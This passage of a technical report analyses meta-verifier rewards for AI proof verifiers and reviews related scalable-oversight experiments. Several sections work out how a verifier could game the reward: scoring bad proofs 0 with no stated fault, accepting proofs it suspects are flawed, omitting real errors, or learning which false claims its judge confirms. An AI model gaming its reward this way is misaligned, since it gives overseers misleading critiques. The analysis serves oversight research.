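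The fifth row shows a remaining gap. A verifier that can recognize a bad proof but cannot find the flaw can still earn half the reward by scoring the proof 0 and reporting no faults. That is more than it would earn by guessing wrong, and the same as it would earn by finding the real flaw and adding one false fault. Such a critique invents no faults, but it gives a prover nothing to fix.

### When does it pay to report a fault?

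Shao and colleagues do not analyze what their reward encourages a verifier to do when it is uncertain. The calculations here are this report's own, based on their formulas, and start from the assumption that the meta-verifier grades perfectly.

Suppose the verifier can tell that a proof deserves 0.5. Perhaps it has learned that proofs of this kind by this prover usually have some small gap. It suspects one particular step, and the probability that the fault is real is $p$. If it reports the fault and scores the proof 0.5, then $R_{\text{score}}$ is 1 and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

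$$1 \times \left[\,p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0\,\right] = p.$$

If the verifier reports no faults and accepts the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ is 0.5 and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 1, so the reward is 0.5. If it reports no faults but scores the proof 0.5, $R_{\text{score}}$ is 1 and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.5 because the score doesn't fit the empty list of faults, so the reward is also 0.5. Reporting the fault gives a higher reward only if $p$ is above 0.5.

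Under the first reward, the same verifier would earn 1 by reporting the fault and 0.5 by accepting the proof, even if $p$ were close to zero. In this case, the meta-verifier changes the verifier's best strategy from always reporting a fault to reporting one only if it is more likely real than not, which seems a reasonable standard for a reviewer.

A verifier often won't know whether a proof is flawed. Suppose it has checked everything except one suspicious step, which has a real fault with probability $p$. The proof deserves 0.5 if the fault is real and 1 if not. Accepting the proof earns $1 - p/2$ on average under either reward. Reporting the fault earns $0.5 + p/2$ under the first reward but only $p$ with the meta-verifier. The meta-verifier therefore raises the break-even point from $p = 1/2$ to $p = 2/3$.

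At $p = 0.6$, for example, the first reward gives 0.8 for reporting the fault and 0.7 for accepting the proof. Adding the meta-verifier lowers the reward for reporting to 0.6 and leaves the reward for accepting at 0.7, so the verifier gets a higher reward for accepting a proof that, by its own estimate, probably contains an error.

If the suspected fault is fatal, the break-even point is 1/2 with or without the meta-verifier. Giving 0 to a valid proof already makes $R_{\text{score}}$ zero, so a bad grade for the critique can't reduce the reward further, and the extra caution applies only to minor errors.

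| What the verifier believes | First reward: report if $p$ exceeds | With meta-verifier: report if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The proof deserves 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The proof deserves 0.5 if this fault is real, otherwise 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The proof deserves 0 if this fault is real, otherwise 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An imperfect meta-verifier moves these thresholds. Let $a$ be the chance that it confirms a real fault and $b$ the chance that it confirms a false one. In the first row of the table, reporting pays if $pa + (1-p)b$ is more than 0.5, or

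$$p > \frac{0.5 - b}{a - b}.$$

A lenient meta-verifier with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$ lowers the threshold to 0.43, while a strict one with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.05$ raises it to 0.6. A developer who wants a verifier to report more faults could therefore tolerate some false confirmations, but more of the reported faults would be hallucinated.

The reward also affects how many faults a critique lists. Suppose a verifier has found one fault that it is certain of and that fully explains the proof's score. It already expects a reward of 1. If it adds a second fault with probability $q$ of being real, it expects

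$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5q,$$

which is less than 1 unless $q$ is also 1. The best policy is to report the certain fault and stop. That is fine if the only purpose is to score the proof. It is less helpful to a prover that will use the critique for a revision, because the prover may fix one fault and then have to go through another round to hear about the next.

When each possible flaw is unlikely to be real, reporting many can again do better than reporting one. Suppose a verifier correctly scores a proof 0 and has found ten possible flaws, each with an independent 20% chance of being real and fatal. Reporting one gets 0.2 on average. Reporting all ten gets about 0.45, because there is an 89% chance that at least one is real, and a mixture of real and false faults gets 0.5. Scoring the proof 0 without reporting any faults would get slightly more, but a verifier that has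 learned always to give a reason might still report all ten. The rubric could discourage this by basing the grade on the share of reported faults that are real.

A language model does not calculate any of this when it writes a critique. Reinforcement learning moves its average behavior toward whatever gets more reward, and may stop well short of the best policy. A small change in the verifier's caution could also be hard to see in the published results. Its overall accuracy stayed the same, but it could have accepted a few more proofs, both flawed and valid, without changing that figure.

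### False alarms and omissions

The second rubric explicitly excludes missed errors. If a critique calls a wrong step correct, the meta-verifier ignores that mistake. If a critique finds no faults, the meta-verifier must treat its analysis of errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. A critique that accepts a badly flawed proof with a score of 1 therefore gets full marks.

In DeepSeek's training, a critique lost reward for missing an error only if the omission moved its score for the proof away from the expert's. Missing a proof's only error reduces $R_{\text{score}}$ to zero if the error is fatal and halves it if the error is minor. A critique that finds one of three fatal errors can therefore earn the same full reward as one that finds all three.

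This also means the meta-verifier can't train a verifier on its own. Without expert scores or some substitute, the reward would be $R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$, which a verifier could maximize by accepting every proof. When DeepSeek later stopped using human labels, it had to find missed errors by generating many independent critiques of each proof.

The narrow rubric helps because it gives the meta-verifier a much smaller task. The meta-verifier can check each objection in the critique against the relevant step, without solving the problem or deciding whether the whole proof is right. To look for missed errors, it would have to read the entire proof as a verifier does, and it might miss the same ones.

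*ScalePRM* (2025), which describes a method for training models that score individual steps, takes the broader approach. Its prompt for the second model lists four kinds of mistake: missing an error, flagging a correct step, giving a bad explanation for a correct label, and reaching a verdict that doesn't follow from the analysis of the steps. The second model may have to evaluate each step again to find missed errors. This could catch false accepts that DeepSeek's meta-verifier would pass, but it repeats most of the first model's work.

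Another way to penalize omissions is to have experts mark the errors in each training proof. Kong and colleagues did this for their verifier, and a model then compared each critique with the expert's annotation. A critique scored 1 for finding all the relevant errors without any significant false ones, 0.75 for finding the main error but not everything else, 0.5 for a correct rejection with poor reasons, and 0 for the wrong verdict. This reward penalizes both missed errors and invented ones. However, it gives 0.5 to a critique that rejects a bad proof for an invented reason, while DeepSeek's reward gives such a critique nothing. It also works only on proofs that an expert has annotated, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier can judge a critique of any proof.

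Even expert graders may miss some of the errors that the verifier misses. As DeepSeek's training went on, the team sped up annotation by showing annotators several model critiques of each proof. Annotators who concentrated on the faults raised in those critiques could have overlooked an error that every critique had missed. The proof would then have entered the training data with too high a score, and the verifier would have earned full reward for missing the error again.

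NVIDIA's olympiad system shows that models can share such omissions. Moshkov and colleagues compared the official results with scores from the system's own verifier and from a separate jury of models. The verifier and the jury each put the total at about 32 points, while the official graders gave 30. The difference came entirely from problems 3 and 6, where both the verifier and the jury gave credit to proofs that earned only one point out of seven from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot the models shared. The system did not use the meta-verification rubric during the contest, so the result is not evidence against the rubric. But a meta-verifier using that rubric could not have corrected the mistake, because it would have had no reported fault to check.

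## Whether judging a critique is easier than judging a proof

A meta-verifier is only useful if checking a critique is easier than reviewing the proof again. While speeding up their annotation, Shao and colleagues concluded that reviewing reported faults is easier than finding faults from scratch, and that language models need fewer examples to learn to review them. They report no experiment comparing the two tasks.

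Judging a critique is arguably easier than judging a proof because there is much less to search. Someone looking for faults in a proof has to consider every step without knowing what kind of mistake to expect, while someone checking a critique starts with a definite claim about a particular step.

### One flaw, two tasks

Take the problem "Prove that $n^3 - n$ is a multiple of 24 for every odd $n$", and this attempt:

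> 1. $n^3 - n = (n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$, a product of three consecutive integers.
> 2. One of them is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so the product is a multiple of 6.
> 3. Since $n$ is odd, $n-1$ and $n+1$ are both even, so the product is a multiple of 4.
> 4. A multiple of both 6 and 4 is a multiple of $6 \times 4 = 24$.

The theorem is true and the first three steps are correct, but step 4 is wrong. To find the flaw, a verifier has to check the factorization, the facts about consecutive integers and the final inference. Trying small cases doesn't help, because $n = 3$, 5 and 7 give 24, 120 and 336, which are all multiples of 24.

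Suppose a critique is that step 4 fails because 12 is a multiple of both 6 and 4 but not of 24. A meta-verifier can confirm this with three divisions, without checking the first three steps. A false critique can be just as easy to reject. If the objection is that $n-1$ might be odd, the meta-verifier only has to check that $n$ is odd.

Judging whether the fault justifies the score is harder. One more line would repair the proof: of two consecutive even numbers, one is a multiple of 4, so the product is a multiple of 8 as well as 3. One grader might call the mistake minor because it is easy to repair, while another might call it fatal because the conclusion depends on it. To judge the score, the meta-verifier has to assess how the step fits into the whole proof.

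Checking single claims also helps with long proofs, where small error rates add up. If a verifier wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, it has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of raising at least one false objection to a valid 100-step proof. If a meta-verifier independently confirms 10% of false objections, the chance that at least one remains falls to $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 10\%$.

### Tests on mathematics

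The most direct test is in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, the OSVerify paper. In it, gpt-oss-120b judged solutions to research problems from First Proof and, separately, individual errors that a model had proposed in such solutions. Its AUROC was 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

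The two scores are for different sets of items, and some of the proposed errors may have been easy to dismiss. But the gap is large, and the model had no special training for either task.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can often check a specific alleged error in a 50-page proof even if they can't certify the whole proof. In the paper's experiment, eight models wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answered each other's questions and criticized the answers. According to the much stronger GPT-5.4, the weakest model, GPT-3.5, answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's verdicts on critiques.

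That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the reported errors were real. Critics called 618 answers incorrect, and a panel of models upheld 566 of those claims, so a judge that upheld every claim would have matched the panel about 92% of the time. GPT-3.5 could also fail on easy cases. In one, the answerer admitted confusing two norms, and GPT-3.5 ruled in the answerer's favor because of the admission.

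### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested people as well as models. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. Of the 32, 22 had science or technical backgrounds. Each of the five tasks had 64 multiple-choice questions. Only one task was mathematical, with questions from China's college entrance exam, and none involved proofs.

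At the first level, a participant answered a question and gave reasons. At the second, a participant read two such answers, wrote a critique and chose an answer. At the third, a participant read both answers and two critiques, then chose an answer. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question.

Someone at the third level benefits from four earlier pieces of work, so higher accuracy alone would be weak evidence. Wen and colleagues therefore also took majority votes among critiques for comparison, which by their count required about the same total effort.

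| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques, equal effort | Minutes at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% | 14.6, 14.6, 15.5 |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 18.4, 17.0, 15.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 17.8, 13.9, 10.3 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% | 16.7, 16.0, 15.0 |
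| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% | 16.3, 15.5, 12.6 |

Accuracy rose at every level on all five tasks. People also did more than count earlier opinions. In mathematics, they achieved 90.6% accuracy, whereas following the majority of the answers and critiques they had read would have given 81.3%.

The advantage over voting among critiques was much smaller, at 4.0 percentage points in mathematics and between 0 and 2.6 on the other tasks. Mathematics was the only task on which critiques of critiques took longer than answering the question. Adding another level raised accuracy in mathematics to 93.8%, which is two more correct answers out of 64.

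The experiment also differs from meta-verification in that participants had to answer the original question, not judge whether a critique was accurate. They could therefore ignore the critiques and solve the problem themselves.

In a second experiment, the same people judged the work of two Qwen2.5 models on harder questions. On the mathematics questions, they scored 43.8% alone, while the larger model scored 63.3%. They scored 68.8% when they saw the model's answers and 70.3% when they also saw its critiques, so most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. Adding the model's critiques of its critiques lowered their accuracy to 65.6%.

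Models working without people gained much less. On the harder questions in MATH, a set of competition problems with final answers, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% when it critiqued its answers. Two further levels of critique raised it only to 35.9%. Across the models and datasets that Wen and colleagues tried, critiques at any level mostly gave little or no improvement over the original answers.

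The models seem to have mainly aggregated the answers they were given. Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers it was critiquing were right, 55.5% when only one was right, and 1.1% when both were wrong. The 1.1% is partly explained by the fact that questions with two wrong answers tend to be hard. But when one of the answers was right, the model did little better than picking between them at random. Gemma2 9B, another small model, gave the right answer when both inputs were wrong 13.6% of the time at the first level of critique and 2.7% at the third.

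Wen and colleagues suggest training models to find critical errors "rather than merely aggregating lower-level judgments". DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier for the job, whereas these were small models from 2024 without such training. How the task is posed may also matter. In OSVerify, a model judges whether one alleged error is real and serious, which is harder to do by counting votes.

### Weak judges and weak critics

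Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a similar difference between checking a critique and accepting it unchecked. A strong model answered a question, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In the baseline, the strong model defended its answer with no critic. The main experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, not mathematics.

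The critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers) by 14 to 16 points, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true in the two failures, so the results don't show which condition mattered, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Judges in the successful pairings did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that the team reviewed from full debates. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, that share fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one, because the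 judge tended to summarize the critic's argument instead of testing it. A developer can test a meta-verifier for this problem by giving it confident but false critiques.

A single critique gave almost all the benefit. Letting the models reply to each other changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticize a stronger one. The mathematical part of the study used 60 final-answer problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% of them on its first attempt and 75.0% after revising its answers in response to critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which could solve only 40.0% itself. The gain was two problems, and the experiment did not test whether Qwen3-8B would have improved just as much by revising without a critique.

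Bad critiques lowered another strong model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions. Without critiques, the model found the right answer within four attempts 74.8% of the time. With critiques selected because they had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, the rate was 68.2%.

Jin and colleagues therefore kept a critique for training only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. A proof has no final answer to check, so filtering critiques this way would already require a reliable verifier.

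### Where the advantage runs out

Judging critiques cannot catch faults that no critique reports, and DeepSeek's rubric deliberately gives full marks to a critique that reports none. Marro and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, where an answer with no proven error has survived scrutiny but has not been shown to be correct. They looked for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other, since at least one of each pair must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 4.2% of 3,779 pairs. The rate was at least 14% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of answers from the strongest models. This test can miss wrong answers, because two answers with the same mistake would not contradict each other.

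OSVerify reached this limit on the Hard2Verify test set. Training the model that checks proposed errors did not improve results there, because that model already caught nearly all the invalid solutions in which the first model had proposed a real error.

A false claim can also take as much understanding to reject as the proof takes to verify. Consider this proof that there are infinitely many primes:

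> Suppose $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are all the primes, and let $N = p_1 \cdots p_k + 1$. No $p_i$ divides $N$, so $N$ is prime. But $N$ is larger than every $p_i$, a contradiction.

A critique might include the objection that $N$ need not be prime, since $2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 + 1 = 30{,}031 = 59 \times 509$. The arithmetic is right, but the proof is still valid because it assumes that the list contains every prime, so if $N$ were composite, one of the $p_i$ would have to divide it. If the proof had started with an arbitrary list of primes, the same objection would be correct. A meta-verifier that checks only the quoted step and the calculation would confirm a hallucinated fault.

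*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) has evidence of this problem in computer code. Experts judged Python solutions and also arguments about whether such solutions were correct. Their F1 score was 0.984 on the solutions and only 0.890 on the arguments, the opposite of what the premise predicts. A larger share of the arguments were flawed, which affects F1, but this alone would have lowered the score only to about 0.976 if the experts had been equally accurate on both.

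The hardest arguments reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, which is the case DeepSeek built its meta-verifier to catch. The best model correctly explained what was wrong with such an argument 40.1% of the time, compared with 26.4% for experts. An explanation counted as correct only if it matched one annotator's account, so some of the failures may be disagreements between experts. Even so, people are not reliable at this task by default, and a meta-verifier trained on their grades could learn their mistakes.

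In research mathematics, judging how serious a fault is can be the difficult part. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a report on an AI agent for open problems, describes a model that identified the weak point in a proof but recommended only minor revisions. Once given a human solution, it identified the missing part as substantial and recommended major revisions. On another problem, the agent's critic accepted an incorrect proof that relied on a technical assertion its references did not prove. To catch this error, a reader would have to know or look up what those references prove.

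The earlier calculation for a 100-step proof assumed that the verifier and meta-verifier make independent mistakes. If similar training has given them the same misconception, the meta-verifier could confirm most of the resulting false objections instead of 10%.

A meta-verifier can therefore narrow the supervision gap when a supervisor could not have found a fault but can judge it once someone points it out. In those cases, it can discard hallucinated faults and save experts from rereading whole proofs. It does not narrow the gap if the verifier misses the fault or if judging the fault takes knowledge that the meta-verifier lacks.

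## What the second layer adds, as measured

In November 2025, Shao and colleagues reported one direct measurement of the meta-verifier's effect on their verifier. On proofs set aside for validation, the average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores did not change.

A critique can only get 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.85 means that between 15% of critiques (if every flawed one got 0) and 30% (if every flawed one got 0.5) had something wrong with them. At 0.96, the range is 4% to 8%. That would be a large improvement, but the grades came from the same meta-verifier whose grades the verifier had just been trained to raise. The verifier could have learned to write better critiques or learned which false claims this meta-verifier tends to confirm, and we can't determine which from those grades alone.

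The average also includes critiques that report no faults, which get full marks automatically. If 40% of critiques reported none, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.75 to 0.93. The critiques probably contain fewer false claims, but they may leave out more real faults because the reward favors reporting only the safest objection. Nobody measured whether they do.

The second verifier had more training than the first and learned from the graded critiques. Shao and colleagues also don't report results for a control verifier that had the same extra training but was rewarded for scores alone.

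An independent test would fix these problems by comparing two verifiers that differ only in their reward. Mathematicians, or a model that took no part in the training, would grade critiques without knowing which verifier wrote them, and would count both missed and invented faults. The test would report TPR and TNR separately, not just overall accuracy.

### A controlled comparison outside mathematics

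*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) uses a similar design for general answers rather than proofs. The judge sees two responses to a request, lists reasons and picks the better one. Human experts had already done the same, and GPT-5 split their comments into separate points. The main measure, rationale consistency, is the share of these human points that also appear in the judge's list.

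The team trained two versions of each model with the same procedure but different rewards. They rewarded one version only for making the right pick. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well the model's reasons matched the human ones. A Qwen model compared the reasons during training, and DeepSeek-R1 compared them in the final test.

| Training | Human points recovered, general tasks | Human points recovered, creative writing |
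|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the pick | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for the pick and the reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training the model only on which response it picked made its reasons worse. The share that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons reversed this, although most of the improvement over the untrained model disappeared on creative writing, which was a new subject with new annotators.

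The models that gave better reasons also picked correctly more often. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the larger model was right 75.7% of the time with the simple reward and 82.0% with the combined one. For the smaller model, the figures were 70.0% and 79.1%. The two versions had earned almost identical rewards for their picks during training, so a developer who tracked only those rewards would have missed the improvement.

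There is some reason to expect a similar effect for proofs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that models often pick the better of two responses while giving a flawed critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 26% of the time, and a small specialized judge 44%. On mathematics problems, models very rarely reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning, because there are too many possible answers to guess the right one by luck. A verifier that accepts or rejects a proof is more like the judge of two responses in this respect, because it has only two options.

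### Giving the judge the expert's notes

Kong and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for proofs in AdvancedMathBench (July 2026). Their meta-verifier is reference-anchored, meaning it is given an expert's annotation of the proof along with the problem, the proof and the critique. DeepSeek's is reference-free, so it must determine whether a reported fault exists without such an annotation.

Under the anchored prompt, the meta-verifier may not regrade the proof. It only has to decide whether the critique and the expert's notes describe the same errors, which takes much less mathematical skill. The meta-verifier was gpt-oss-120b, which rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs as a verifier. It may still be able to compare two reviews, but success at that would be little evidence of how well it could judge a critique without the expert's notes.

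One attempted proof from the benchmark shows how the two designs differ. The claim to be proved is that the circle is the shortest closed curve around a given area. Step 9 assumes that the only candidate for a shortest curve is the shortest, without proving that a shortest curve exists. The expert marked this error as fatal and a mix-up of sign conventions in step 5 as recoverable, meaning a small correction would fix it.

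The table applies both rubrics to five possible critiques, assuming that the judges make no mistakes and that each critique's score fits the faults it reports. The middle column multiplies DeepSeek's reference-free grade by its reward for matching the expert's score of 0.

| Critique | Reference-free grade | DeepSeek's full reward | Reference-anchored grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports both errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
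| Reports only the fatal error | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Reports only the recoverable error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rejects the proof for an invented fault | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Accepts the proof | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The anchored grade is the only one that takes marks off for missing the slip in step 5. (The appendix gives 0.75 and 0.5 for the two middle grades, while the main text gives 0.5 and 0.25 when describing training.)

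The anchored design has its own weakness because it treats the expert's notes as complete. If a critique reports a real error in step 3 that the expert overlooked, the anchored judge counts that report as false, while a reference-free judge could confirm it.

A correct solution to the problem is a much weaker aid than notes on the proof itself. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 models on marking 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, most with planted errors. It measured agreement with human marks, which ran from 0 to 7, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and large disagreements count for more. Two experts reached 0.76, and the best model reached 0.53 without help. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, agreement rose by 0.06 on average but stayed below 0.70 for every model.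 GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with the extra material because they often failed to follow the reference solution.

The same study has some evidence that a second layer can improve the marks. In a method called MABGrader, a model writes an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then rates how fair the arguments are over sixteen rounds, rating the leading candidates more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with experts to 0.63, from 0.46 with the best of three prompts and a majority vote over sixteen attempts. Agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.28 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the test covered only 48 solutions to six problems.

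### The 888 proofs

Kong and colleagues took their problems from Chinese university examinations, doctoral qualifying examinations, a student mathematics contest and textbooks. Several models wrote proofs, and a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview, judged each one repeatedly. The team kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied and dropped those that were easy for it to judge. Experts with PhD-level training then read each remaining proof and noted the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, because the first error in a model's proof is often trivial.

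These choices make the test hard. The proofs are more confusing than a typical batch, at least for Intern-S2-Preview, and even one recoverable error makes a proof invalid.

The table gives scores for six of the eleven model configurations, first for the verdict alone and then with credit for the critique. The paper only has scores for models from mid-2026 or earlier.

| Verifier (July 2026) | TPR | TNR, verdict | TNR, with critique | Balanced F1, verdict | Balanced F1, with critique |
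|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1% | 65.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 73.9% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 55.0% | 47.9% |
| Mean of all eleven | 85.3% | 57.5% | 45.2% | 66.8% | 57.8% |

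Grading the critiques lowered mean TNR by 12.3 points and mean balanced F1 by 9.0. The gap between verdicts and explanations is probably wider, because the appendix applies the partial credits to benchmark scores too, so a correct rejection with an invented reason still seems to earn 0.5. GPT-5.5's TNRs with and without critique grading imply an average credit of 0.75 per correct rejection. If the lowest credit is 0.5, at least about half of its correct rejections did not fully match the expert's reason. Treating both TNRs as simple counts of proofs would suggest only a quarter.

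Of the six, Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest average credit per correct rejection, 0.92, but rejects the smallest share of invalid proofs. Its average is probably high because it mainly rejects proofs with obvious errors, which are also easy to explain. This is a further reason for caution about DeepSeek's 0.96, since a verifier can get a high average grade for its critiques and still miss most of the errors.

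Kong and colleagues also classified the errors GPT-5.5 missed in the 112 invalid proofs it accepted. The missed error was an unjustified logical leap in 51 proofs, a wrong calculation in 15, and an incomplete argument in 14. In another 11, it was only a wrong citation, such as crediting an equality to step 4 when it comes from steps 2 and 3. Many mathematicians would accept a proof with that kind of error, so some of these false accepts result from the strict standard.

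A meta-verifier that checked GPT-5.5's critiques afterwards could correct some of the model's 95 rejections of valid proofs, but none of its 112 acceptances of invalid ones. The balance was even less favorable for Intern-S2-Preview, which rejected 17 valid proofs and accepted 251 invalid ones. Improving that model's verdicts would require using the second layer in training, to change how the verifier itself evaluates proofs.

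### The ablation, row by row

Kong and colleagues used Intern-S2-Preview, adding one component at a time and testing each version on 94 proofs held out from training. Their verifier also receives a reference solution, unlike the models in the 888-proof test.

| Version | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% | 54.9% |
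| Reward for verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% | 59.5% |
| Reward for verdicts and critiques | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 62.6% |
| + extra expert annotation | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| + added valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% | 72.2% |
| + unanimity over eight passes | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% | 73.9% |

Rewarding correct verdicts made the verifier much stricter. It rejected more invalid proofs but also more valid ones, and its F1 rose by 4.9 points.

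Replacing that reward with the meta-verifier's grade tests the second layer. TNR rose from 67.3% to 72.1% and F1 from 66.4% to 69.0%, with almost no change in TPR. These figures depend only on the verdicts, not on any model's opinion of the critiques. In that respect they are better evidence than DeepSeek's rise from 0.85 to 0.96.

The 4.8% difference could be chance, because the test used only 94 proofs. Even if all 94 had been invalid, 4.8% of them would be only 4.5 proofs. The percentages in the last row fit 27 of 34 valid proofs and 51 of 60 invalid ones, and 4.8% of 60 is about three. Even if the second version caught every invalid proof that the first one did and three more, a sign test would give a 25% chance of a split at least that lopsided between two equally good verifiers. Most of the rows don't correspond to whole numbers of proofs, so the team may have averaged several runs.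 Averaging reduces the noise from the verifier giving different verdicts on the same proof, but there are still only about 60 invalid proofs.

The critiques themselves hardly improved. Dividing the true negative rate (TNR) with critiques by the TNR for verdicts gives the average credit per correct rejection, which was 0.83 before training, 0.81 with the verdict reward and 0.82 with the new reward. DeepSeek reported the opposite, with better critiques and no change in the accuracy of the scores. One possible explanation is that Kong and colleagues' reward gives partial credit for invented reasons.

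The team next trained the verifier on more expert-annotated proofs, which made it worse. They again chose proofs on which verdicts varied, bringing the total to about 2,000 training examples. Most of the new proofs were flawed. TNR rose to 79.8%, but TPR fell to 56.8%, and F1 fell back to 66.4%, its value with the verdict reward alone.

A lopsided training set can do this even if every label is correct. Suppose that what a verifier sees in a proof is twice as likely if the proof is valid as if it is flawed. If half of all proofs are valid, the chance that this one is valid is two in three, and the verifier should accept it. If only a fifth are valid, the chance is

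$$\frac{0.2 \times 2}{0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3},$$

and the verifier does better by rejecting it. A verifier trained on the second mix will learn to reject doubtful proofs, and will go on doing so when the mix changes.

To restore the balance, Kong and colleagues asked the original models to repair their flawed proofs using the experts' corrections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the repairs, and about 1,200 that passed went into the training set as valid proofs. TPR rose to 81.4%, which meant accepting about eight more of the 34 valid proofs and fewer than two additional invalid ones. F1 rose by 12.7 points to 79.1%.

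Some of that gain only reversed the loss from the previous step. Together, the two changes to the data still raised F1 by 10.1 points, about four times the 2.6 points from the meta-verification reward. On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 70.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.9%. Intern-S2-Preview, a much smaller model, scored just below both after the meta-verification reward was added and well above both after the data was balanced.

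The last change was to accept a proof only if eight separate passes all accepted it. This caught about five more invalid proofs and lost fewer than one valid proof, for an F1 of 82.1%.

Kong and colleagues did not train a verifier on the balanced data with the verdict reward alone, so the table is missing that comparison. A score of 76% would have suggested that the critique reward still helps once the data are balanced, and a score of 79% that it doesn't. This matters to a developer with a limited budget because the verdict reward needs only a label for each proof, while the anchored reward needs an expert to locate and explain the errors.

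### Multiplying the rewards or separating them

In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) ran another set of ablations, this time on images. They trained verifiers to decide whether a picture fits a written prompt and, if not, to draw a box around the error. Because the training data include the correct box, a simple formula for how much the verifier's box overlaps it can replace the meta-verifier. This worked about as well as having a model compare written explanations.

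| Version | OmniVerifier-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.650 | 0.654 |
| Rewards multiplied | 0.661 | 0.671 |
| Rewards separate | 0.668 | 0.680 |

The scores measure how accurately the models judge pictures on a test called ViVerBench. The gains are small and may not be due to the second reward, because the comparison is with the starting models, not with models given the same amount of extra training on verdicts. Scores on some tasks also fell even though the averages rose. With separate rewards, OmniVerifier-7B improved from 0.527 to 0.710 at counting objects but fell from 0.728 to 0.589 on robotics tasks.

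The argument for separating the rewards applies to proofs too. If a verifier's verdict is wrong, a multiplied reward is zero however good the explanation is, so the verifier learns nothing about explaining errors from that attempt. Zhang and colleagues show that if the verdict is right a fraction $p$ of the time, the signal-to-noise ratio in training for explanations is at most $p$ times what it would be with a separate reward. A verifier that rejects only half of all flawed proofs would lose at least half of that ratio. DeepSeek's version is less strict, since a score that is half a point off still gets half the reward.

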